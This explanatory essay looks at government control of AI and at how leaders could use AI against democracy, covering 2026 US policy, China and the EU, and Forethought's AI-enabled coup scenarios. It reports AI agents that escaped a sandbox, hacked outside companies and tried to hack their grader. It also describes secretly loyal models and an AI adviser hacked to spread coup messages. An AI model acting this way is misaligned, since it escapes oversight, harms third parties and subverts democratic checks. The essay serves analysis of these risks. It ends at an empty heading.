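# Government leadership of the AI transition and the risk that governments use AI against democracy

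## What is the worry, and how far do governments already steer AI?

In October 2026 President Donald Trump set up a task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate United States policy on advanced artificial intelligence. He chose Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies, to lead it. The other leaders, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and protects consumers; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

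There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Over the preceding months, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations, and intelligence officials know more than most people about break-ins. A government that wants to hold AI companies accountable for such incidents needs officials with expertise and some authority. But Clayton and Michael also represent agencies that could use the same technology for surveillance and war, and all four leaders answer to one politician.

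A government-led transition, in which the state, and not companies alone, sets the pace, rules or direction of advanced AI, poses a dilemma. Many people want it because AI companies are racing each other and nobody can hold them to their promises. Others fear what a government could do with the technology once in charge of it. Rulers have always needed many people to watch, persuade and coerce a population, and some of those people refuse, resign or talk to journalists. A ruler with capable enough AI would need fewer of these people.

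### What counts as democracy, and as losing it

The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, points out in a paper on AI and democracy that people define democracy in different ways. Some stress direct participation and public deliberation, others representative institutions, and others wider social and economic conditions. Because the worry here is about rulers who escape control, a country counts as a democracy for this purpose if parties can really contest its elections, citizens have rights that the government must respect, the courts are independent, the press is free, and voters or legislators can remove officials from office. A country can still hold formally contested elections while losing the other protections.

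Democracies mostly break down in one of two ways. In democratic backsliding, officeholders gradually weaken elections, courts, the press or the legislature, often by lawful means and with a plausible reason for each step. Hungary after 2010 is the example political scientists cite most. In an executive coup, a sitting head of government seizes unchecked power, often through moves that look legal. Alberto Fujimori did so in Peru in 1992, when he dissolved Congress and suspended the courts with the army's support. Backsliding can make a coup easier, because courts are less likely to stop a leader who has spent years filling them with allies.

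Democracy was in decline before any of today's AI systems existed. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project that scores countries on their political institutions, found that the level of democracy the average person in the world enjoyed in 2024 had fallen back to that of 1985. It counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, and democracies had not been the smaller group for twenty years. By the figures that Carnegie cites, almost 40 percent of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic, and about 5 percent in countries that are becoming more democratic. The first of these measures gives more weight to populous countries, so a decline in one very large country can move it a long way, but the count of countries points in the same direction. (V-Dem publishes new scores every spring, so these are not its most recent.)

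Since 2009, more people have lived in autocratising countries than in democratising ones. AI did not start this trend, which was under way more than a decade before chatbots built on large language models reached the public. The leaders who drove it used ordinary tools such as friendly judges, tax inspectors and purchased newspapers. AI might change how far and how fast such leaders can go, and how hard it is to reverse what they have done.

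Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Some of the danger to democracy requires neither, since much less capable AI can sort intercepted messages or draft a million official letters.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Marine Corps guidance for carrying out the order treats SI as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. The Super Intelligence Force is therefore a task force on AI in general. The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is the renamed Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and its programs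 and contracts continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Below, "superintelligence" as one word has the stricter meaning, and the two-word form appears only in official names and quotations.

### Degrees of state leadership

A government can lead by regulation. Legislators or agencies write rules, companies keep building AI, and a regulator checks that the companies comply. This gives the state authority over companies but few AI systems of its own.

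A government can also lead by procurement, buying AI systems and writing conditions into the contracts. A large enough customer can shape what the industry builds, and it has working systems as soon as it signs. Partnership goes further, with officials and companies pooling data, computing power, staff or intelligence about threats, and perhaps testing new models together. In a state-run project, the government directs the development work itself. The most concentrated version is a centralised project, which gathers a country's leading AI development in one state-directed organisation. Finally, several governments could hand authority to an international body, either an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025, but no international body yet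 has power over the companies that build the most advanced models.

For democracy, how tightly a state binds AI companies matters separately from how much AI power it acquires for itself, and a single scale from weak to strong leadership mixes the two. A strict regulator with few computers binds companies tightly but gains little power that anyone could turn on citizens. A defence ministry can gain a great deal of power by buying the best models on permissive terms, without restraining anyone. It therefore helps to ask whether each measure binds companies, the government's own use of AI, or both.

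### The United States

Most of the safety measures Washington asked of AI companies in 2026 were voluntary. The main document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

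Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Eastland (2026) noted in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. She also saw it as a real shift for an administration that had distrusted outside safety evaluators. The signatories named no common auditor or testing method and are to work out the standards among themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They were already doing some of what they promised, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The chief executives of Microsoft and of Palantir, a major supplier of data-analysis software to governments, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

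The companies have since attached dates to their promises. Task force members met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of the result. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. The dates make a broken promise easier to see, but they add no penalty for breaking one. The signatories did write that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

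The accord relies on companies to keep their word and does not bind the government. Its four layers deal with models that misbehave, and would not stop an official from misusing a model that works correctly.

An earlier measure was broadly similar. In the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), of 2 June, Trump directed agencies to work on the security risks of advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, one of their tasks was to design by 1 August a framework, also voluntary, under which companies would disclose their models to the government.

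The Super Intelligence Force could eventually produce something firmer. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The report is therefore due about 12 February 2027. It is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to the Hindustan Times, which lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, an investor and the administration's former AI coordinator, are outside advisers.

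One sentence in the charter makes the laboratories ultimately responsible for the risks and opportunities that their models amplify, and leaves the federal government to understand the change and enforce the country's laws, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian article that relays a copy obtained by POLITICO. This division fits the accord and treats AI risk as something that companies create and the government polices. The item on civil liberties is the obvious place for the report to address the government's own conduct, and whether it does so will be an important test of the exercise.

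For now, the task force imposes no binding rules. According to Stan, its first meeting did not discuss new laws, and it commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Michael is building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. Clayton has suggested that such reporting might become compulsory. In an interview covered by MeriTalk (2026), he said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. He said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat.

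Even without new rules, a demand like that carries weight because it comes from officials with other powers over the company. In the visa case, it looks like a sensible use of those powers, but governing this way leaves little for a court or legislature to review. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with authorisation from Congress. She worried that the task force would be too weak. The lack of authorisation also adds to the risk that it could become too strong, because Congress did not define its powers, and the charter lets Wiles extend its life or pass its functions to another agency.

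The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, in the National Law Review, explains that the group organises the department's civil and criminal enforcement on AI. It can ask prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI-related investigation, and again before they bring charges or settle. This enforcement binds companies through existing laws. Such coordination is ordinary in a large department and avoids duplicate cases. It also gives the attorney general's chosen deputies an early view of every case they ask about.

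A separate document sets rules for the government's own use of AI. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), published in June, Trump instructed the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies not to develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. These are among the abuses that critics fear, and it matters that a president has forbidden them in writing. But the ban does not cover surveillance that is authorised and lawful, including kinds that were too laborious to do on a large scale before AI. Trump also ordered a classified annex. Like other such documents, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Its limits hold as long as the executive branch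 chooses to apply them to itself, and a president can rescind them, as Trump rescinded his predecessor's in the same memorandum.

The memorandum is much firmer with suppliers. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed. No commander wants a supplier to be able to switch off a system in the middle of an operation. But a company's power to withdraw its product is also a check on misuse, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has centered on limits of this sort. Procurement on these terms is well under way. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*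 (2026), records agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The closest the United States has to a state-run project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry. The Department of Energy is to build a national platform that joins federal scientific data to computing power and AI models, with tools for experiments that AI systems run partly or wholly by themselves. The White House's *Executive Order No. 14363. Launching the Genesis Mission* subjects the platform to rules on classification, privacy and intellectual property, which bind the government's handling of data, but it puts no general duty on AI companies. The mission is far from a centralised project, because the leading general-purpose models stay with the companies that make them.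 Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* noted that the order set milestones from 60 to 270 days but named no budget. The platform's mission included national security from the start, and in the June memorandum Trump told the Energy Secretary to work with other agencies through the Genesis Mission on ways to apply AI to national security.

Together, these measures show that the government steers AI more as a customer than as a regulator. It has acquired advanced AI for its most secret networks faster than it has gained legal authority over the companies that build it, and it wrote most of the limits on its own use of AI.

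### China and the European Union

China regulates AI companies much more tightly. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies offering such services to the public must keep output in line with "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. The measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a ministry's internal systems are exempt. China's 2021 law on personal information does apply to state bodies, but they need not tell people about the use of their data when doing so would impede official duties, and no independent court enforces the law. Although China was not a democracy to begin with, and so is not an example of backsliding, its rules show that binding regulation of AI companies can extend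 a government's control over speech. Strict regulation alone is therefore not evidence that citizens are safe.

The European Union also leads by binding regulation, but with a different aim. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, puts duties on companies that sell AI systems in the EU and on organisations that use them. Developers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Public authorities count as users, so the Act binds governments as well as companies, and it specifically limits some of what police and other state bodies may do. Independent courts can review how officials apply it. Of the three powers, the EU comes nearest to holding companies and governments to the same law, but it has fewer developers to regulate on its own territory, since most of the leading ones are American or Chinese. The Act also has a large exception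 for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor runs them.

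## Why do many people want governments to lead?

In July 2026 a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies. These included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused training of its models.

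OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. A week later 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted Washington to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) soon counted more than 1,200 signatories. They wanted the means to slow AI down in case they are ever needed, so CNN went further than the text when it reported the letter as a call to slow AI down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

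### Companies in a race

People who work at AI companies often say that they would like to go slower but can't do it alone. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both be better off if both slowed down, but a company that slows alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rival, and a company whose rival slows can pull ahead by carrying on. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off. Promises to slow down don't help, because each company has the same reason to break them. A government can punish any company that exceeds an agreed pace, making it unprofitable to race.

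*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the pace at which companies improve their models. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors. Amodei fears that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This timeline is one executive's forecast, and people can take the breach seriously without accepting it.

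Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The likely obstacle is competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so even companies that trusted each other might need the government's permission to slow down together.

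Companies have nonetheless taken some steps alone. OpenAI paused its training, and Anthropic promised to admit evaluators before any rival had agreed to do the same. Altman then made a similar commitment, according to the commentator Alberto's newsletter, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls such imitation a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence by trying to stay in front. The examples from 2026 don't settle the matter, because a temporary pause and a few outside evaluators are much smaller sacrifices than falling permanently behind.

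It's also unclear whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. If their leaders fear a disaster as much as they say, each company would rather slow down as long as the others did too, and races only because it expects them to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Such companies mainly need reliable proof of what their rivals are doing, so evaluators and legal permission to coordinate might be enough. If the leaders care most about winning, only penalties will hold them back. Legislators can't be sure which motive is stronger, which is a good reason to have penalties available even if verification turns out to be enough.

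### What only a state can do

A company that opens itself to inspection can usually choose what the inspectors see, and only public authorities can require it to disclose the rest. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law with yearly independent audits, public safety reports, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. Compulsory reporting matters most when an incident has no victim outside the company. Hugging Face could report a break-in to its own systems, but outsiders might never hear of an agent that misbehaved entirely inside the company that built it.

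California, New York and Illinois already have laws that force AI companies to disclose information, so a government can do this without running an AI project or even being a national government. OpenAI wants Congress to build on those laws and override state laws that deal with the same risks. That would give companies a single set of rules, but if federal enforcement were weak, the public would have no state regulators to fall back on for those risks.

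The risk of theft is another reason to involve the state. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has in effect copied the model, and foreign intelligence services are among the likely thieves. OpenAI points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats that no company can match. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants stronger protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. In OpenAI's plan, however, companies still guard their own weights under requirements set by law. This is an argument for the state to warn, inspect and help companies rather than hold the models itself. OpenAI and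 Anthropic would also benefit from public help in guarding their most valuable property.

The case for government leadership is strongest in dealings with other countries. An American company cannot negotiate limits on AI with Beijing or inspect Chinese data centres. After the Chinese state visit to Washington in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The hotline is a modest start because it would not limit what either country builds, but no group of companies could have arranged it.

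### Who should decide

Some people would want governments to lead even if companies behaved perfectly. A paper from the Ash Center (2024), a Harvard centre that studies democracy, argues that building AGI is a choice, that it will affect everyone, and that letting a few companies make it alone is "self-evidently undemocratic". A company's board can't represent a whole society, however good its intentions. On this view, the public should decide whether to build AGI at all, as well as what precautions to take.

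OpenAI agrees that no single company should set the pace, but its proposal gives the public much less power than that principle suggests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release and could recommend changes, but it could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Both companies support "public leadership" in some sense, but OpenAI's plan would give voters only information, without the veto they would have under Amodei's.

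Anyone who thinks elected governments should set the pace of AI has to accept that they may choose a fast one, which people who want a slowdown may not like. Trump, for example, won an election and has rejected a slowdown. But a president's four-year mandate is a weak justification for a choice that later governments may be unable to reverse, especially since voters choose a president on many issues at once. A decision by the legislature would represent more voters, because the opposition also has seats there. Even then, Americans would be deciding for many people in other countries who have no vote.

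### The narrow corridor

In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that people need a state to protect them from domination by others, but also need protection from the state. They therefore reject the assumption, sometimes made by people who distrust governments, that a weaker state means a freer society. They define liberty as freedom from violence, intimidation and other demeaning acts, together with the ability to make choices without fear of unreasonable punishment. MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* explains their view that liberty survives in a corridor between a state too weak to protect anyone and a state too strong for anyone to resist. They call these extremes the absent and the despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's image of the state.

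State and society have to grow stronger together to stay in the corridor. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. One of their examples is the Frankish kingdom under Clovis, around the year 511, which combined what remained of Roman administration with the assemblies of Germanic tribes. In ancient China, by contrast, the rulers of Qin built a state that overpowered society, and later dynasties largely kept that imbalance. The United States illustrates the opposite danger, because its founders limited the federal government so much that it failed to protect enslaved people, and later African American citizens, from violence and domination by others.

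*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a contest between elites and citizens. Elites build up state capacity, which makes the economy more productive and helps them control society. Citizens can build up their own capacity to act together. The outcome depends on how strong each side is at the start. If society begins much stronger, the state remains weak, and if elites begin much stronger, they become despots. When the sides are fairly evenly matched, each has a reason to keep investing so as not to fall behind. An earlier version of the paper, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, says that this contest produces the most capable states.

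The model helps explain why the same AI could have different effects in different countries. Where courts, newspapers and civic groups are strong, a government that gains new tools may push citizens to organise and demand more of it. Where these institutions are already weak, the same tools could leave citizens permanently unable to control the government. getAbstract's *The Emergence of Liberty Is Perhaps Even More Surprising than Economic Growth* similarly argues that society has to become more vigilant when a state takes on new tasks.

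As a review from the libertarian Cato Institute points out, the theory requires the state's power to keep growing if a country is to stay in the corridor. If society's power cannot grow as fast, advice to build a stronger state is dangerous. The historical cases also don't give officials a way to measure how close their country is to either edge. The book gives good reasons to reject the idea that a weak state is a safe one, but officials can't use it to decide how much AI a ministry should have.

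### What AGI could do to the corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the idea of the corridor to AI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They define AGI as AI that performs at the level of the top tenth of skilled adults, and argue that such AI could push a society out of the corridor in either direction. They examine the effects at three levels of government.

If an AI system can do an official's work better and more cheaply, good administration seems to require using it. Some citizens would gain. For example, the US tax agency's automated audits fall heavily on low-paid workers who claim a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check. These audits disproportionately burden Black single mothers. A more capable system could take people's circumstances into account and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can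 punish an AI system as they would a dishonest official, and one model used across many agencies could repeat the same mistake in all of them. People also expect officials to take personal responsibility and stay loyal to the public interest, and it's uncertain whether AI systems can do this reliably.

In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine decisions and few or no officials deal with the public directly. Until now this has suited simple, repetitive work, but AGI could extend it to nearly everything an agency does, perhaps through one large system that runs many copies of itself. Such an agency could be fast and consistent. But unless its designers deliberately spread control among many people, a handful at the top would make the decisions, which some writers consider incompatible with free institutions. This is perhaps the most worrying part of their argument, because the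 danger remains even if the AI works exactly as intended.

The third level is the political system, specifically how citizens tell the government what they want. Researchers have experimented with AI models that predict a person's views on policy. A much better version, a "digital twin", might answer consultations or even vote on behalf of someone who lacks the time. This could give a say to many people whom politicians now seldom hear from. It could also distort the result if the twins are inaccurate or open to manipulation, and people who leave politics to a proxy may miss something valuable about taking part.

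The absent Leviathan, a collapse of public authority, would come about if AI spread to private groups faster than governments could adapt. Such groups could hide their finances and communications, interfere with elections or organise insurgencies. The July breach slightly resembles this, since the attack came from inside one private company and hit others. But it did little damage, and a security failure at one company is very different from such a collapse.

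Bullock and colleagues had no AGI to study, so they reason from theories of public administration and from weaker AI systems. They can therefore show that both dangers are plausible, but not which is more likely. Their sensible but general recommendations are that governments combine AI systems with human officials who keep real oversight, and that governments invest in technologies that protect privacy.

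### The case against

The simplest objection to government leadership is that governments may not be good at it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes states that have formal authority over digital systems but lack the technical means to use it. This problem is often worst in poorer countries, which depend on infrastructure they don't control. Better technology doesn't necessarily solve it. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a fraud-detection model that correctly identified bogus firms, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. Legislatures are also slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

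Governments can hire experts, but many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. OpenAI suggests that researchers serve temporary tours of duty at CAISI. This would bring in badly needed knowledge, but the researchers may expect to return to the industry they are supposed to check. Such arrangements carry a familiar risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company in the lead could well benefit from rules that slow everyone down. Amodei may be sincere and right, but this is a good reason not to let him write the rules. Karpf wants regulation but objects to an industry regulating itself. His objection applies quite well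 to the White House Accord, whose signatories are to work out their own standards.

A third group of critics worries that officials will want the power for themselves. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing US law is probably enough for the government to take control of AGI as a military and national security technology, in which case officials would not need to ask Congress first. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) adds that agencies which rely on AI may become less able to resist extreme policies, even ones adopted through legitimate channels. This objection is in tension with the one about competence, because more experts, more computing power and closer ties to the intelligence agencies would make a government better at overseeing AI but also more dangerous if its leaders had bad intentions.

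The Trump administration objects that regulation would give China the lead. According to Alberto, Trump answered the September call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins". The concern has some basis, because an American law would not slow down Chinese laboratories, and Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He argues that the United States can go somewhat slower without falling behind if it keeps advanced chips away from China and protects its models from theft. Whether he is right depends on how large the American lead is and how long it would last. Alberto reports that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. A joint slowdown may therefore be hard to negotiate.

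The China argument is much weaker against other kinds of regulation. Audits, incident reports and better protection of model weights need not slow a company much, and protecting the weights would help preserve the lead over China.

### What both sides accept

Few supporters or critics of public leadership think that a company should be the only judge of its own models, and even the Trump administration has asked companies to accept outside auditors. Both sides also agree that the government has to understand advanced AI. Bullock writes in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that a government that moves too slowly lets bad actors "run circles around" it, and that moving too fast, with too few safeguards, invites surveillance and other harmful uses.

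Many people who want the state to lead also want limits on its power. Amodei would let the government block dangerous models, but he would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder noted that his June essay presents the state both as a legitimate protector and as a possible instrument of tyranny. Trump has forbidden the use of AI for unlawful surveillance in a memorandum. The remaining disagreement is over who should enforce such limits, and whether a president can be trusted to do so without courts, legislators or officials who can refuse him.

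## How could AI free a leader from the people who can refuse orders?

On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy refused too. The next official in line carried out the order that evening. But the refusals caused such an outcry that the House of Representatives opened an impeachment inquiry, and Nixon left office within ten months.

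Every leader depends on people who could refuse an order, as Richardson did. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak a plan to the press, and workers can strike. A leader who expects this will often not give the order.

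If AI systems could do these people's jobs and would obey any order, the leader would no longer need the cooperation of anyone who could refuse. The check on his power would remain if the systems refused unlawful orders, or if they couldn't do the work and he still needed people to do it.

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI to do what once required many human supporters. In April 2025, three researchers at Forethought considered AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers. They described this as far beyond existing AI, but noted that many people in the field thought it plausible within five or ten years. Their argument is therefore about what a leader could do with future systems, and much of it doesn't apply to the systems governments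 use today.

### How coups work without AI

Soldiers can refuse orders, but this doesn't reliably prevent coups. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In the AXRP podcast episode *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a few plotters can take over an army that mostly doesn't support them. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so each tries to end up on the winning side, and the plotters' main task is to make everyone believe that the coup has already succeeded. They might capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals are with them, or call the generals to a meeting, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army can be enough if the rest stay quiet, even when most of them would prefer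 the old government.

The plotters still have to find that tenth, and in mature democracies they rarely can, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too. A new regime also needs people outside the military. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana after which the officers handed power back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were unhappy with how the country was run.

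Democracies have been more vulnerable to executive coups. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. A president who dismantles the checks on his power one at a time doesn't need an armed takeover, but he does need many people to go along with him, so he has to give them justifications they can believe. If AI replaced some of those people, he would have fewer to convince.

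### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three conditions that would make such a seizure of power much easier. One is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce openly obeys one leader above the law or the institution it works for. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president wants AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts let him go ahead, and AI replaces the staff. In another scenario, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which should come first.

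The military scenario is the more worrying of the two because it doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. In many countries the head of state formally commands the armed forces, so it sounds reasonable that he should command the robots as well. To refuse him, a robot would have to judge for itself that an order was illegal, perhaps in a constitutional crisis in which the president and the courts disagreed about the law. Many people would be reluctant to give machines that discretion. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says it might even be legal under current US law to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions.

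An AI with a secret loyalty is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its stated users. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to create one, though an official or a foreign government could also do so. The executive would first replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then have those systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army would eventually buy one of them. In 2025 this would have been very hard to do secretly, because it took a lot of technical work by people who might have told others. It would become easier if AI did the work, although methods of detecting secret loyalties may also improve.

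The third condition is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. This doesn't require any AI in the army or the civil service. Forethought gives several reasons to expect it: training costs are rising beyond what most organisations can pay, the first company to automate its own research might pull far ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects for security. Managers inside the leading project would probably restrict dangerous capabilities such as advanced hacking. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted access for himself, citing productivity, and a president could do the same, citing national security.

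Each of these conditions makes the others easier to bring about. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary US government programme, Project Prometheus, whose director replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. Because no outside organisation has comparable AI, none can find the loyalties he hides in later systems. The armed forces buy those systems, and he eventually uses them to surround the White House. The president is the victim in this story, and a real head of state who centralises AI to control it could likewise be creating a rival.

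### From emergency powers to a dissolved legislature

Forethought describes an executive coup that is less like science fiction because it mostly uses the ordinary tools of politics. A head of state first puts all of his country's most advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security. He alone can then use a huge AI workforce that is better than any human at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis.

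His party then wins landslide victories with messages and influence campaigns that the AI tailors to voters. He also uses the AI to watch the population and bring lawsuits against his opponents. This is selective enforcement, the use of valid laws mainly against opponents. Governments often have legal powers that they don't use fully because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit. He next has the AI carry out a devastating cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. By then he has so much influence over public opinion, and so few institutions can still check him, that he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with his own governing body.

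Some of these steps are much easier to believe than others. Using cheap AI lawyers to harass opponents requires the least new technology. The landslides require AI that can persuade voters far better than the opposition's human and AI campaigners can, and the staged attack has to deceive the country's security agencies. The scenario also leaves out how the army responds when the legislature is dissolved. Fujimori had the army's support in Peru. A leader without loyal robots would still need soldiers to support him, or at least to stay in their barracks, so the plan depends heavily on opposition having faded before the final step.

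Even so, a leader could fail at the last two steps and still do great damage. If he stopped after the lawsuits and the surveillance, the country would still hold elections, but the opposition would be much less likely to win them.

Forethought also describes a military coup in which AI plays the role that radio stations played in earlier coups. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A group of senior officers hacks it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The soldiers are all still human and free to refuse, but the plotters overcome this by controlling what they believe about one another.

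### What it takes for everyone to comply

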